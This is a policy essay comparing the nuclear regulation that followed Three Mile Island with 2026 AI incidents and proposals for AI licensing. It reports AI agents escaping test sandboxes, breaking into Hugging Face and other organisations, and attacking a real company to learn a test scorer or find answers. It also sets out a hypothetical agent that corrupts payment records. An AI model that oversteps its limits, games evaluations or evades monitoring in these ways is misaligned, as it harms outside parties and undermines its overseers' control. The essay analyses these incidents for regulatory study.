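The proposal for very small reactors again raises the question of which accidents are credible enough to analyze. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) explains that an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, and could choose to analyze only the worst "credible" accident. In 1978 regulators did not consider an accident like the one at TMI-2 credible enough to analyze. But a reactor under the proposed limit of 10 metric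 tons of fuel generally produces much less decay heat than a large reactor, so a mistaken judgment would matter less.

The industry argues that the NRC wastes time. Joe Dominguez, the chief executive of Constellation, which owns more American reactors than any other company, said at the signing that "we're answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. The complaint has some merit. The Kemeny Commission also thought the rules distracted people from what mattered, and its proposal to rank equipment by importance resembles the "risk-informed" methods the NRC now favors.

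Faster licensing may save less than the industry hopes. The two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, the only U.S. reactors licensed and finished under the modern process, took about four years to license and more than eleven to build. Most of their overruns came after the NRC approved the reactors.

The NRC is also losing staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "the people that we've lost are the very senior, most experienced folks". Trump had dismissed another commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, which weakens the old argument that a president can't easily pressure a five-member commission. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that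 the NRC narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in November 2026. That committee had asked for a study of unlikely accidents at TMI-2 before the reactor began commercial operation.

The staff losses and the deadlines are more worrying together than separately. An agency with fewer experienced people and a deadline for every application will probably move staff away from work that has no deadline, such as studying incidents at operating plants. The NRC did this before 1979 without a White House order. Nieh and his colleagues can correctly point out that the legal standard for a license has not changed and that operating reactors have a much better record than they did then. But the plants achieved that record under the closer supervision that the agency now plans to reduce.

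### Restarting Unit 1

Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money against cheap natural gas. In September 2024, Constellation announced that it would reopen the plant as the Crane Clean Energy Center and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Crane Clean Energy Center (CCEC)*. Demand from data centers had made the reactor worth repairing. Unit 2, the damaged reactor, belongs to another company and is not part of the plan.

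The owner of a closed reactor has given up the authority to operate it and must regain that authority before restarting. According to the NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center*, Constellation has to return the equipment to working order, make any upgrades the restored license requires and persuade the NRC to restore its authority to operate. The first inspection of the steam generators since the closure, in 2024, found some wear but nothing that had threatened their integrity.

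The NRC completed its environmental review of the Crane restart in September 2026 and found no significant impact. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that Constellation has a $1 billion federal loan, still needs an exemption and three license changes, and expects to produce 835 megawatts from 2027, a year earlier than it originally planned. The old license would let the reactor run until April 2034, and Constellation wants to extend it to 2054.

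Palisades, in Michigan, is further along and has had more trouble. In 1976–79 its risk of an unplanned shutdown was the highest of the 47 reactors and more than twice the average, but it fell below that average after the reforms. In 2025 the NRC approved its return to operating status, the first such approval for a permanently closed reactor. But after August 30, 2026, a fuel assembly tipped over while workers were lowering fuel into the core, and the restart was put on hold as a result, according to The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026).

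In October the NRC approved a plan to retrieve the assembly. It also told the owner, Holtec, that employees in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. The agency found no violations and said the rest of the plant had a healthy attitude to safety. But those two departments check the parts that go into the reactor, so the NRC depends on them to report faults its own inspectors miss.

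## The AI incidents of 2026 and the law that met them

Constellation needs the NRC's permission to restart Unit 1, but no American company needs a federal license to train an AI model in the data centers that will use the reactor's power, or to release the model. That was still true on December 2, 2026, when Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were writing their own rules because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

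The events of 2026 therefore cannot show how an AI licensing agency behaves after an accident. But they do include something close to a first serious incident. In July, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke into another company's computers. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by itself, for example by running commands or visiting websites.)

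### What the authorities could do

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A provider must also notify the Commission of a very large model, but it does not need a license or prior approval to sell it.

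The main law in force in the United States is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. Since January 1, 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

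*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so quickly that a legislature risks locking in bad rules if it acts early and leaving people exposed if it waits. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state some means of checking their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

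### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no route to the internet. They got out and, without any human directing the attack, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Hugging Face's investigators later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from July 9 to 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The investigators believe the agents inferred that the platform might hold solutions to the test and searched for them instead of solving the problems. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to such tests. The agents also exposed some private data and credentials for the company's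 internal messaging.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. It wrote that the attack "matches the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting", KQED reported. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the company detected unusual activity on July 19 and connected it to the break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued the company, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Depending on which account is right, OpenAI's monitoring either caught the break-in about a week late or missed it entirely.

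*Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on July 30 that the agents had also reached four other public services. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then revealed that its models had breached three organizations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*), and it disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta and Google made similar disclosures. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most were presumably minor, but the number suggests that the companies had not been looking closely before July.

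### Why nobody had to report it

California's reporting law, SB 53, did not apply to any of these incidents. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold.

The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the same is true of loss of control of a model. A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The agents at Hugging Face hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so none of these three fits.

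The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. One could argue that agents that work around a sandbox and then attack an outside company meet that description. The law excludes behavior in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. Someone still has to judge whether the risk is materially higher. The state's reading is defensible, but other readings are possible.

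At TMI-2 the strict rules did not cover the relief valve because nobody had classified it as safety-related. California's drafters made a similar choice when they defined loss of control by whether it harmed people. The definition keeps trivial reports away from a small state office, but it also excludes the near misses from which a regulator could learn most. From January 2027 the office must send the legislature an annual anonymized summary of reported incidents, but on the state's reading of the law, the summary need not include the best-known AI incident of 2026.

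Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed Wiener's broader bill in 2024. OpenAI had fought SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but after the attack it asked the state to extend the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security and compromise confidential information. That would have covered the July attack.

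The EU's AI Act has a related gap because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The main model in the July attack was an unreleased prototype, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. It is therefore unclear how much of the incident the European Commission could have acted on, even if its enforcement powers had begun a month earlier.

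OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' connection to the attack within days of finding it, well inside California's 15-day limit for incidents that do fall under its law. A legal duty would have made more difference in the less famous cases. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office of more than 80 losses of control during testing but made only 27 public.

### Who got to look inside

OpenAI, which had hired outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike, published a technical report on August 26. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the same day. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Hugging Face's account differs slightly in that the agents were looking for solutions, but in both accounts they attacked a real company to do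 better on a test.

METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed. In November OpenAI announced a pilot program that lets METR and three other research groups study its experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo Research, one of the groups, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property. The program still gives outsiders much more access than they had before.

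Government investigators say they have received less. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. The complaint says the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. The Kemeny Commission, by contrast, had sworn testimony.

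### What the companies paused

On August 18, four weeks after its disclosure, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) It held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta's chief executive said the company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

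OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. On September 20, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that no automatic system stopped the run and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. The company had already strengthened its security by then. In response, it paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools, and shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

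The AI companies' pauses were better aimed than the NRC's halt in one respect. They interrupted training and testing, and the July attack had started in an internal test, while the NRC's halt left most running reactors alone. But each company decided what to pause and when to resume. No outsider had to agree that it had fixed the problem, whereas a utility in 1980 had to satisfy the NRC. OpenAI, for example, said in September that it would restart only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

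The companies may still have been fairly strict with themselves. OpenAI shelved a flagship release, an expensive step, though no legal order required it. But it also had investors, customers and several investigators to worry about, so the decision is weak evidence of what a company would do if fewer people were watching.

### What Washington did

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in. On September 30 an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it should not count as a response to the disclosure.

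In mid-September President Trump rejected new guardrails for AI. On September 29 he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord under which the companies would maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. INPO, the nuclear utilities' own inspection body, also had no legal authority, but unlike the accord it had its own inspectors and some influence over its members' insurance.

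The FRONTIER Act has attracted the most attention of the federal bills. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it, also on July 23. It grew out of a draft they had published in June, so it too predates the disclosure. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, submit to outside audits, and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

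The bill would license the auditors, not the developers. According to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach, the government would license competing organizations to verify the developers' work and could revoke the license of any that did poor work. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

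The other dispute is about state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, and could displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, though the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without him.

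Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would go further than the FRONTIER Act by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that an incident would count only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The July attack began in a structured test, and the main model was unreleased and had earned nothing, so the bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it.

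Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act seems a better fit. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a model that tried to evade human oversight, even if no one had been hurt. The requirement would cover only models that the department had already designated as sufficiently dangerous.

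| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Time allowed to report an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with Commission enforcement since August | No undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee, under revision | 72 hours |
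| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | 15 days |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House | 7 days |

Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass by January 3, 2027. Democrats will control both chambers from that day, and incoming committee leaders have promised many investigations of technology companies. House members have also formed a bipartisan caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. The caucus will rely on its members' contacts in industry and government, which seems a poor substitute for investigators who can demand evidence.

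### California turns to older law

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Because SB 53 did not cover the attack, he relied on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that its unsafe tests endangered anyone with a computer on the internet. The complaint also cites intrusions into Australian government websites, the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, as well as an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. No court has ruled on these claims.

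OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the large AI developers had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Other companies did report similar incidents, which supports a rule that covers all of them but does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a business of that size, though a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The injunction Bonta seeks matters more, because it would order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models and so give a court some of the control a licensing agency would have. But a judge acts slowly, can bind only the company in the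 case and has no technical staff.

Two days after the lawsuit, California published its own recommendations for new AI legislation, including ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### Two cases from the fall

On October 25 an AI security tool called ARTEX broke into WorkOS, an American software company. It copied customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and WorkOS noticed the intrusion five days after it began. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that a lone security researcher who had been testing the tool came forward. He said that it had left its test environment by accident and that he had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside firm confirmed that his tool was responsible.

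No frontier AI law would have applied to this man, because he was not training a frontier model. If licenses had existed, the company whose model powered his tool might have had one, but the inspectors overseeing that company would not have been in his office. The NRC never faced this problem because a reactor cannot leave its site.

In November, Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase had outages. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated a contact's theory that a superintelligent AI might be behind them, but said he was 98 percent certain they were not cyberattacks. Investigators have so far pointed to ordinary causes, such as a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at the bank. People now suspect AI in failures that have nothing to do with it, and a regulator that overreacted to such a failure would do some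 harm too.

### An accident or a precursor?

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". The phrase suits the company because it implies that the real accident has not happened yet. On that view, the attack resembles the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, where the same failures occurred as at TMI-2 but the core was not damaged.

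By the standard used for Three Mile Island, OpenAI had an accident in July. People call Three Mile Island an accident because the core melted, which the plant's safety systems were there to prevent, even though public health was never seriously threatened. A sandbox exists to keep agents in, and this one failed so badly that they reached Hugging Face's servers, although nobody was hurt and the company lost little. The standard is harder to apply to AI because developers have no agreed equivalent of the reactor core.

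A more useful question is what kept the damage small, and whether it would do so again. Davis-Besse avoided serious damage in 1977 because it was running at low power and its operators found the open valve quickly. At Hugging Face, the agents seem to have had a narrow aim. If investigators find from the logs that the agents could have done far more damage but had no reason to, the outcome depended on that aim. The danger was smaller than it looks if Hugging Face's defenses stopped them instead.

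More capable agents could also do more harm after an identical escape. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September that a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. This is only a forecast, and he was arguing at the time for the whole industry to slow down. But OpenAI's agents escaped again in September, about ten weeks after the July attack, and the newer models are stronger.

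The most important missing evidence is the full list of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control. With it, someone could estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail in each incident, as Minarick and Kukielka did for reactors. If each loss of control had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 80 was about 8 percent; at 1 in 100, it was about 55 percent. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which figure is closer without knowing how far each agent got and what stopped it.

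On the public evidence, "precursor" seems the better description, because the harm was small and the same kind of failure has recurred at several companies, as it did at Davis-Besse and then at TMI-2. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models had already reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. If so, the Hugging Face attack had its own precursor. More than 50 of the incidents OpenAI admitted to were still not public when he sued, and if one of those did serious damage, the first serious AI accident may have already happened.

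## How an AI licensing regime might respond to a serious incident

A serious AI incident could happen under an existing licensing system, as the accident at Three Mile Island did, or it could lead a government to create one. In 1979, the NRC could halt licensing by not acting on applications. After an AI incident today, American officials would have to rely on general powers while Congress debated new ones.

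A government can use its general powers to suspend an AI model quickly, without a licensing law. Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* describes a case from 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, three days after its release because of the hacking ability it had shown in tests, and the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. A licensing law would normally require the government to state what a company must fix before it can resume. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether restrictions ended because the model became safer or because officials changed their minds.

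Congress would probably start from existing drafts, which differ on who has to prove what. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under a draft Anthropic has circulated, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge to halt it (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

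Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal is the closest to nuclear licensing. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their right to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The company would have to show that its system is safe, whereas Anthropic would put the burden on the government to prove danger. Who has the burden of proof matters most just after an accident, when nobody yet knows what went wrong.

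### A payment network stops

Suppose Congress has created a licensing agency, and a licensed model then disrupts a payment network. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that AI executives anticipate a large event of this kind, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Russell gave Gilman the example of an attack that freezes a country's financial system for weeks and kills people who depend on hospitals and medicine deliveries.

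This hypothetical case is milder. A retailer uses the model as an agent to find out why some card payments fail. The agent discovers a flaw in the payment network's software, uses it to reach the records it needs, and corrupts them. Card payments stop across the country for two days. The model had passed its license review, and thousands of other companies use it. The developer's engineers already work with a stronger, unreleased successor.

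### What to halt

If the agency copied the NRC, it would stop approving new models and leave the one that caused the outage running. The NRC had a decent reason to leave reactors on, because the country needed their electricity. That reason is weaker for a model, because many of its customers could switch to a competitor's within days, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it almost at once.

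*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), submitted to the Senate, lists breaking into other computer systems as behavior that should get a system removed from the market immediately, possibly with a fine for the provider. Withdrawing a model completely would also disrupt customers who use it for harmless work, such as scheduling hospital appointments. The agency could instead cut off the model's access to outside networks until investigators understood the cause of the break-in. The NRC's low-power license for the Sequoyah reactor was a similar compromise.

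The developer's internal use of the successor is easier to overlook. The break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test, and the unreleased successor may be more dangerous than the deployed model. The AI Kill Switch Act could cover the deployed model if that model cost more than $100 million to train and had earned enough. Homeland Security could then order a shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). But the successor would be exempt because nobody has sold it yet.

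Under Anthropic's draft, the agency might struggle to halt anything. If the network normally carries $10 billion of purchases a day, and shoppers make 95 percent of the interrupted purchases later, a two-day outage costs merchants $1 billion in lost sales. The threshold is more than $1 billion, so lawyers could argue for weeks about how to count the damage and how likely it was to recur. A license could avoid this argument by letting the agency impose temporary limits while it looked for the cause.

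A halt on training is the hardest measure to justify by this incident alone, because most training doesn't involve a payment network. The case for a halt depends on how long the investigation takes.

### Who investigates, and with what access

If the agency that approved the model also investigated the incident, it would be investigating its own decision. The NRC's inspectors largely overlooked their own agency's part in the Three Mile Island accident when they investigated it in 1979. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, writes the rules that follow.

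Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, bases the proposed system on both aviation bodies but gives their two jobs to one government agency. Ortega, of the AI testing group Apollo Research, wants this system in place before any disaster. Companies would report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could coordinate emergency measures to limit the harm. It could then demand documents, extensive "black-box" access and some "white-box" access to the model.

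Investigators with black-box access can give the model tasks and watch what it does. White-box access also lets them look at its internal workings, though Ortega acknowledges that no current tool can reliably explain a model's output this way. The investigators of the payment outage might never learn exactly why the agent chose to attack, but they could put it back in the same situation and see whether it attacked again, which nobody could do with TMI-2.

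If the model attacks a payment system once in 100,000 attempts at a task, investigators would have to repeat the task about 300,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing another attack. Besides permission to run these tests, they would need a lot of the developer's computing power and a convincing copy of the payment network, since the model might behave differently if it recognized a test.

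They would also need power over the other companies involved. The network's operator had left a flaw in its software, and the retailer had presumably given the agent more access than it needed. Investigators who could question only the developer would probably blame the model for everything, much as Babcock and Wilcox blamed the reactor operators. The Kemeny Commission could summon anyone, which is one reason its account has held up.

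### What the other licensees would have to change

Ortega would let the agency require every relevant AI company to adopt a fix, as the NRC required all plants to install a direct indicator for the relief valve. Some fixes for the payment case are fairly obvious, such as requiring a person to approve any change an agent makes to financial records and requiring developers to keep complete logs. A company can also update a model on its own servers for all its customers at once, whereas each reactor had to be shut down and rewired separately.

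The agency would also want to know whether anyone had seen the problem before, as operators at Davis-Besse had. Whether it could find out would depend on what counts as a reportable incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that European and Californian rules mostly require companies to report an incident only after it has caused harm. They tested eight criteria of their own on ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents with a clear cause, but they excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, a near miss that a regulator would presumably want to hear about.

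Gomez and colleagues also note that current AI rules treat each incident separately. European banks, by contrast, must group computer failures that share a root cause. Suppose three customers had earlier seen the model probe payment software without damaging it. Each report would look trivial, and only someone who read them together would see the pattern.

Ortega's definition of an incident might have covered them. Before deploying a model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose certain dangers. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it hurt nobody. If the company had claimed that the model could not exploit unknown flaws in real systems, it would have had to report the first customer's experience within a day.

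The definition has two weaknesses. It covers only models released to the public, though Ortega notes that companies could in principle also write such cases for internal use. A company could also reduce its reporting duties by claiming less, so the agency would have to reject vague arguments before it granted the license.

### Whether to rebuild the agency

Carter's reorganization of the NRC, which took effect 18 months after the accident, mainly settled who was in charge in an emergency. An AI agency could settle that before an accident. If five commissioners had to vote before anyone could restrict a model on a Saturday night, the payment network might be down for much longer than two days.

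Other faults would be harder to fix without a new law. Anthropic's draft gives the central role to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress took about twenty years to separate the two roles. Charter fees would partly fund Jayapal's proposed authority, so it might lose income whenever it stopped approving companies.

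The agency would do well to put off any large reorganization until the immediate work was finished, because the same experienced people would have to help the investigators, write the new conditions and supervise the other licensees. The NRC's reviewers were badly stretched in 1979 even without a reorganization.

### Eleven months at AI's pace

The Kemeny Commission reported seven months after the accident, and the NRC issued its first new license after eleven months. The commission's findings still largely applied by then, because the reactors awaiting licenses used designs that were years old. AI models change much faster, so a similar delay could leave an inquiry's findings out of date.

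One common measure of a model's ability is its task horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Recent estimates suggest that this horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(11/4), or about 6.7, during an eleven-month pause in licensing. If a model had a ten-hour horizon at the time of the accident, its successors would have a horizon of about 67 hours when licensing resumed.

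The table applies the same sum to other steps in the response to Three Mile Island, with a slower doubling time for comparison.

| Step after the accident | Months | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny Commission reports | 7 | 3.4 times | 2.0 times |
| Deadline for the most urgent changes | 9 | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| First low-power license | 11 | 6.7 times | 3.0 times |
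| First full-power license | 17 | 19 times | 5.4 times |
| Reorganized NRC | 18 | 23 times | 5.9 times |

A rule written for agents that work for a day may not suit agents that work for more than a week, and the investigators' tests of the old model would be weaker evidence about the new one. This doesn't mean that a model with 6.7 times the horizon is 6.7 times as dangerous.

The calculation assumes that developers keep training. If the agency stopped only releases, the 6.7-fold growth would still happen inside the companies. If it also stopped training, the models would stay roughly where they were, and the investigators could write rules for current models. A training halt becomes more useful the longer the inquiry takes.

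During a halt in training, researchers would still find better methods and companies would still build data centers. If half of the usual doublings come from such work, the first models trained after an eleven-month halt could have about 2.6 times the old horizon, compared with 6.7 times without the halt. Developers could also get more out of existing models by giving them better tools. The agency would have to check that nobody was training in secret, which is difficult when companies use similar chips for training and running models.

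A faster investigation might make a long training halt unnecessary. METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own role in the incident. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow by only about 20 percent in five weeks. The comparison is optimistic because METR had OpenAI's cooperation and a narrower task than the Kemeny Commission's. Still, it suggests that arranging access beforehand would save more time than hurrying the investigators afterwards.

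### Russell's case for licensing

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell argues for a licensing system in which developers must show regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants do. Since "safe" is too vague to test, he would begin with a few red lines, such as a ban on systems copying themselves or breaking into other computers. He admits that a system could meet these requirements and still do harm.

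Russell does not think licensing has to be a great burden. He told the Senate that restaurants need about ten kinds of permit, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open in the United States each year. He says "so be it" if a company can't show that its system meets the criteria.

Nobody can currently prove such things about a large model. A strict agency would therefore license nothing, which Russell might accept, but the history of TMI-2 suggests that an agency would more likely license models without proof. Reactor regulators could not prove safety either and settled for "reasonable assurance", and an AI agency with impatient applicants could easily do the same. Such licensing would still have some value, because the agency could attach conditions and demand records, but it would fall well short of what Russell wants.

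By September 2026, Russell thought slowing AI development was not enough. Amodei had proposed pacing the industry, and Russell compared a simple slowdown to heading for a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track" that a developer could pass only by demonstrating safety, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*.

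### Peer review or resilience?

David Victor, who teaches public policy at the University of California, San Diego, would start with the AI companies. In a September 2026 article for the Los Angeles Times, he divides regulation into two jobs, learning about new risks and punishing rule-breakers. Victor, who sits on the independent advisory board of INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, thinks INPO succeeded because it stuck to learning about risks. The AI companies employ most of the people who understand the technology, and Victor warns that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none.

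He expects that AI companies will not readily lend key engineers to a reviewer who might take secrets back to a competitor, so he would hire people who are worried about the technology and pay them well. He would begin with a few large American developers and expand later.

Enforcement is the weak point, as Victor partly concedes. Companies in other industries regulate themselves because they fear disaster and expect the government to step in if they fail. He thinks the American government may no longer be able to make that threat. The executives at Peach Bottom ignored INPO until the NRC shut the plant down. After the payment outage, peer reviewers might well understand the problem before the agency did, but someone else would need the power to withdraw the model.

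Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that controlling developers is the right approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and that society should prepare to absorb its failures. They oppose licensing and other measures that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, because these are hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on a few companies. They support reporting requirements, whistleblower protections and better defenses.

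The payment outage illustrates their argument. The flaw was in the network, and a criminal with an unlicensed model could have found it just as easily. If the network had had a backup and clean copies of its records, shops might have lost an hour of sales instead of two days. Unlike a license for one developer, a backup would also help against ordinary software bugs.

But resilience takes time to build, and it works best when failures are limited and recoverable. Operators of old financial systems can take months to replace vulnerable software that an AI agent may need only minutes to exploit. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest if they are right that change will be gradual. Much of their program is also compatible with licensing. The NRC's 1980 emergency planning rule was a resilience measure, and the agency enforced it by making approved plans a condition of a license.

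### Rehearsing for a crackdown

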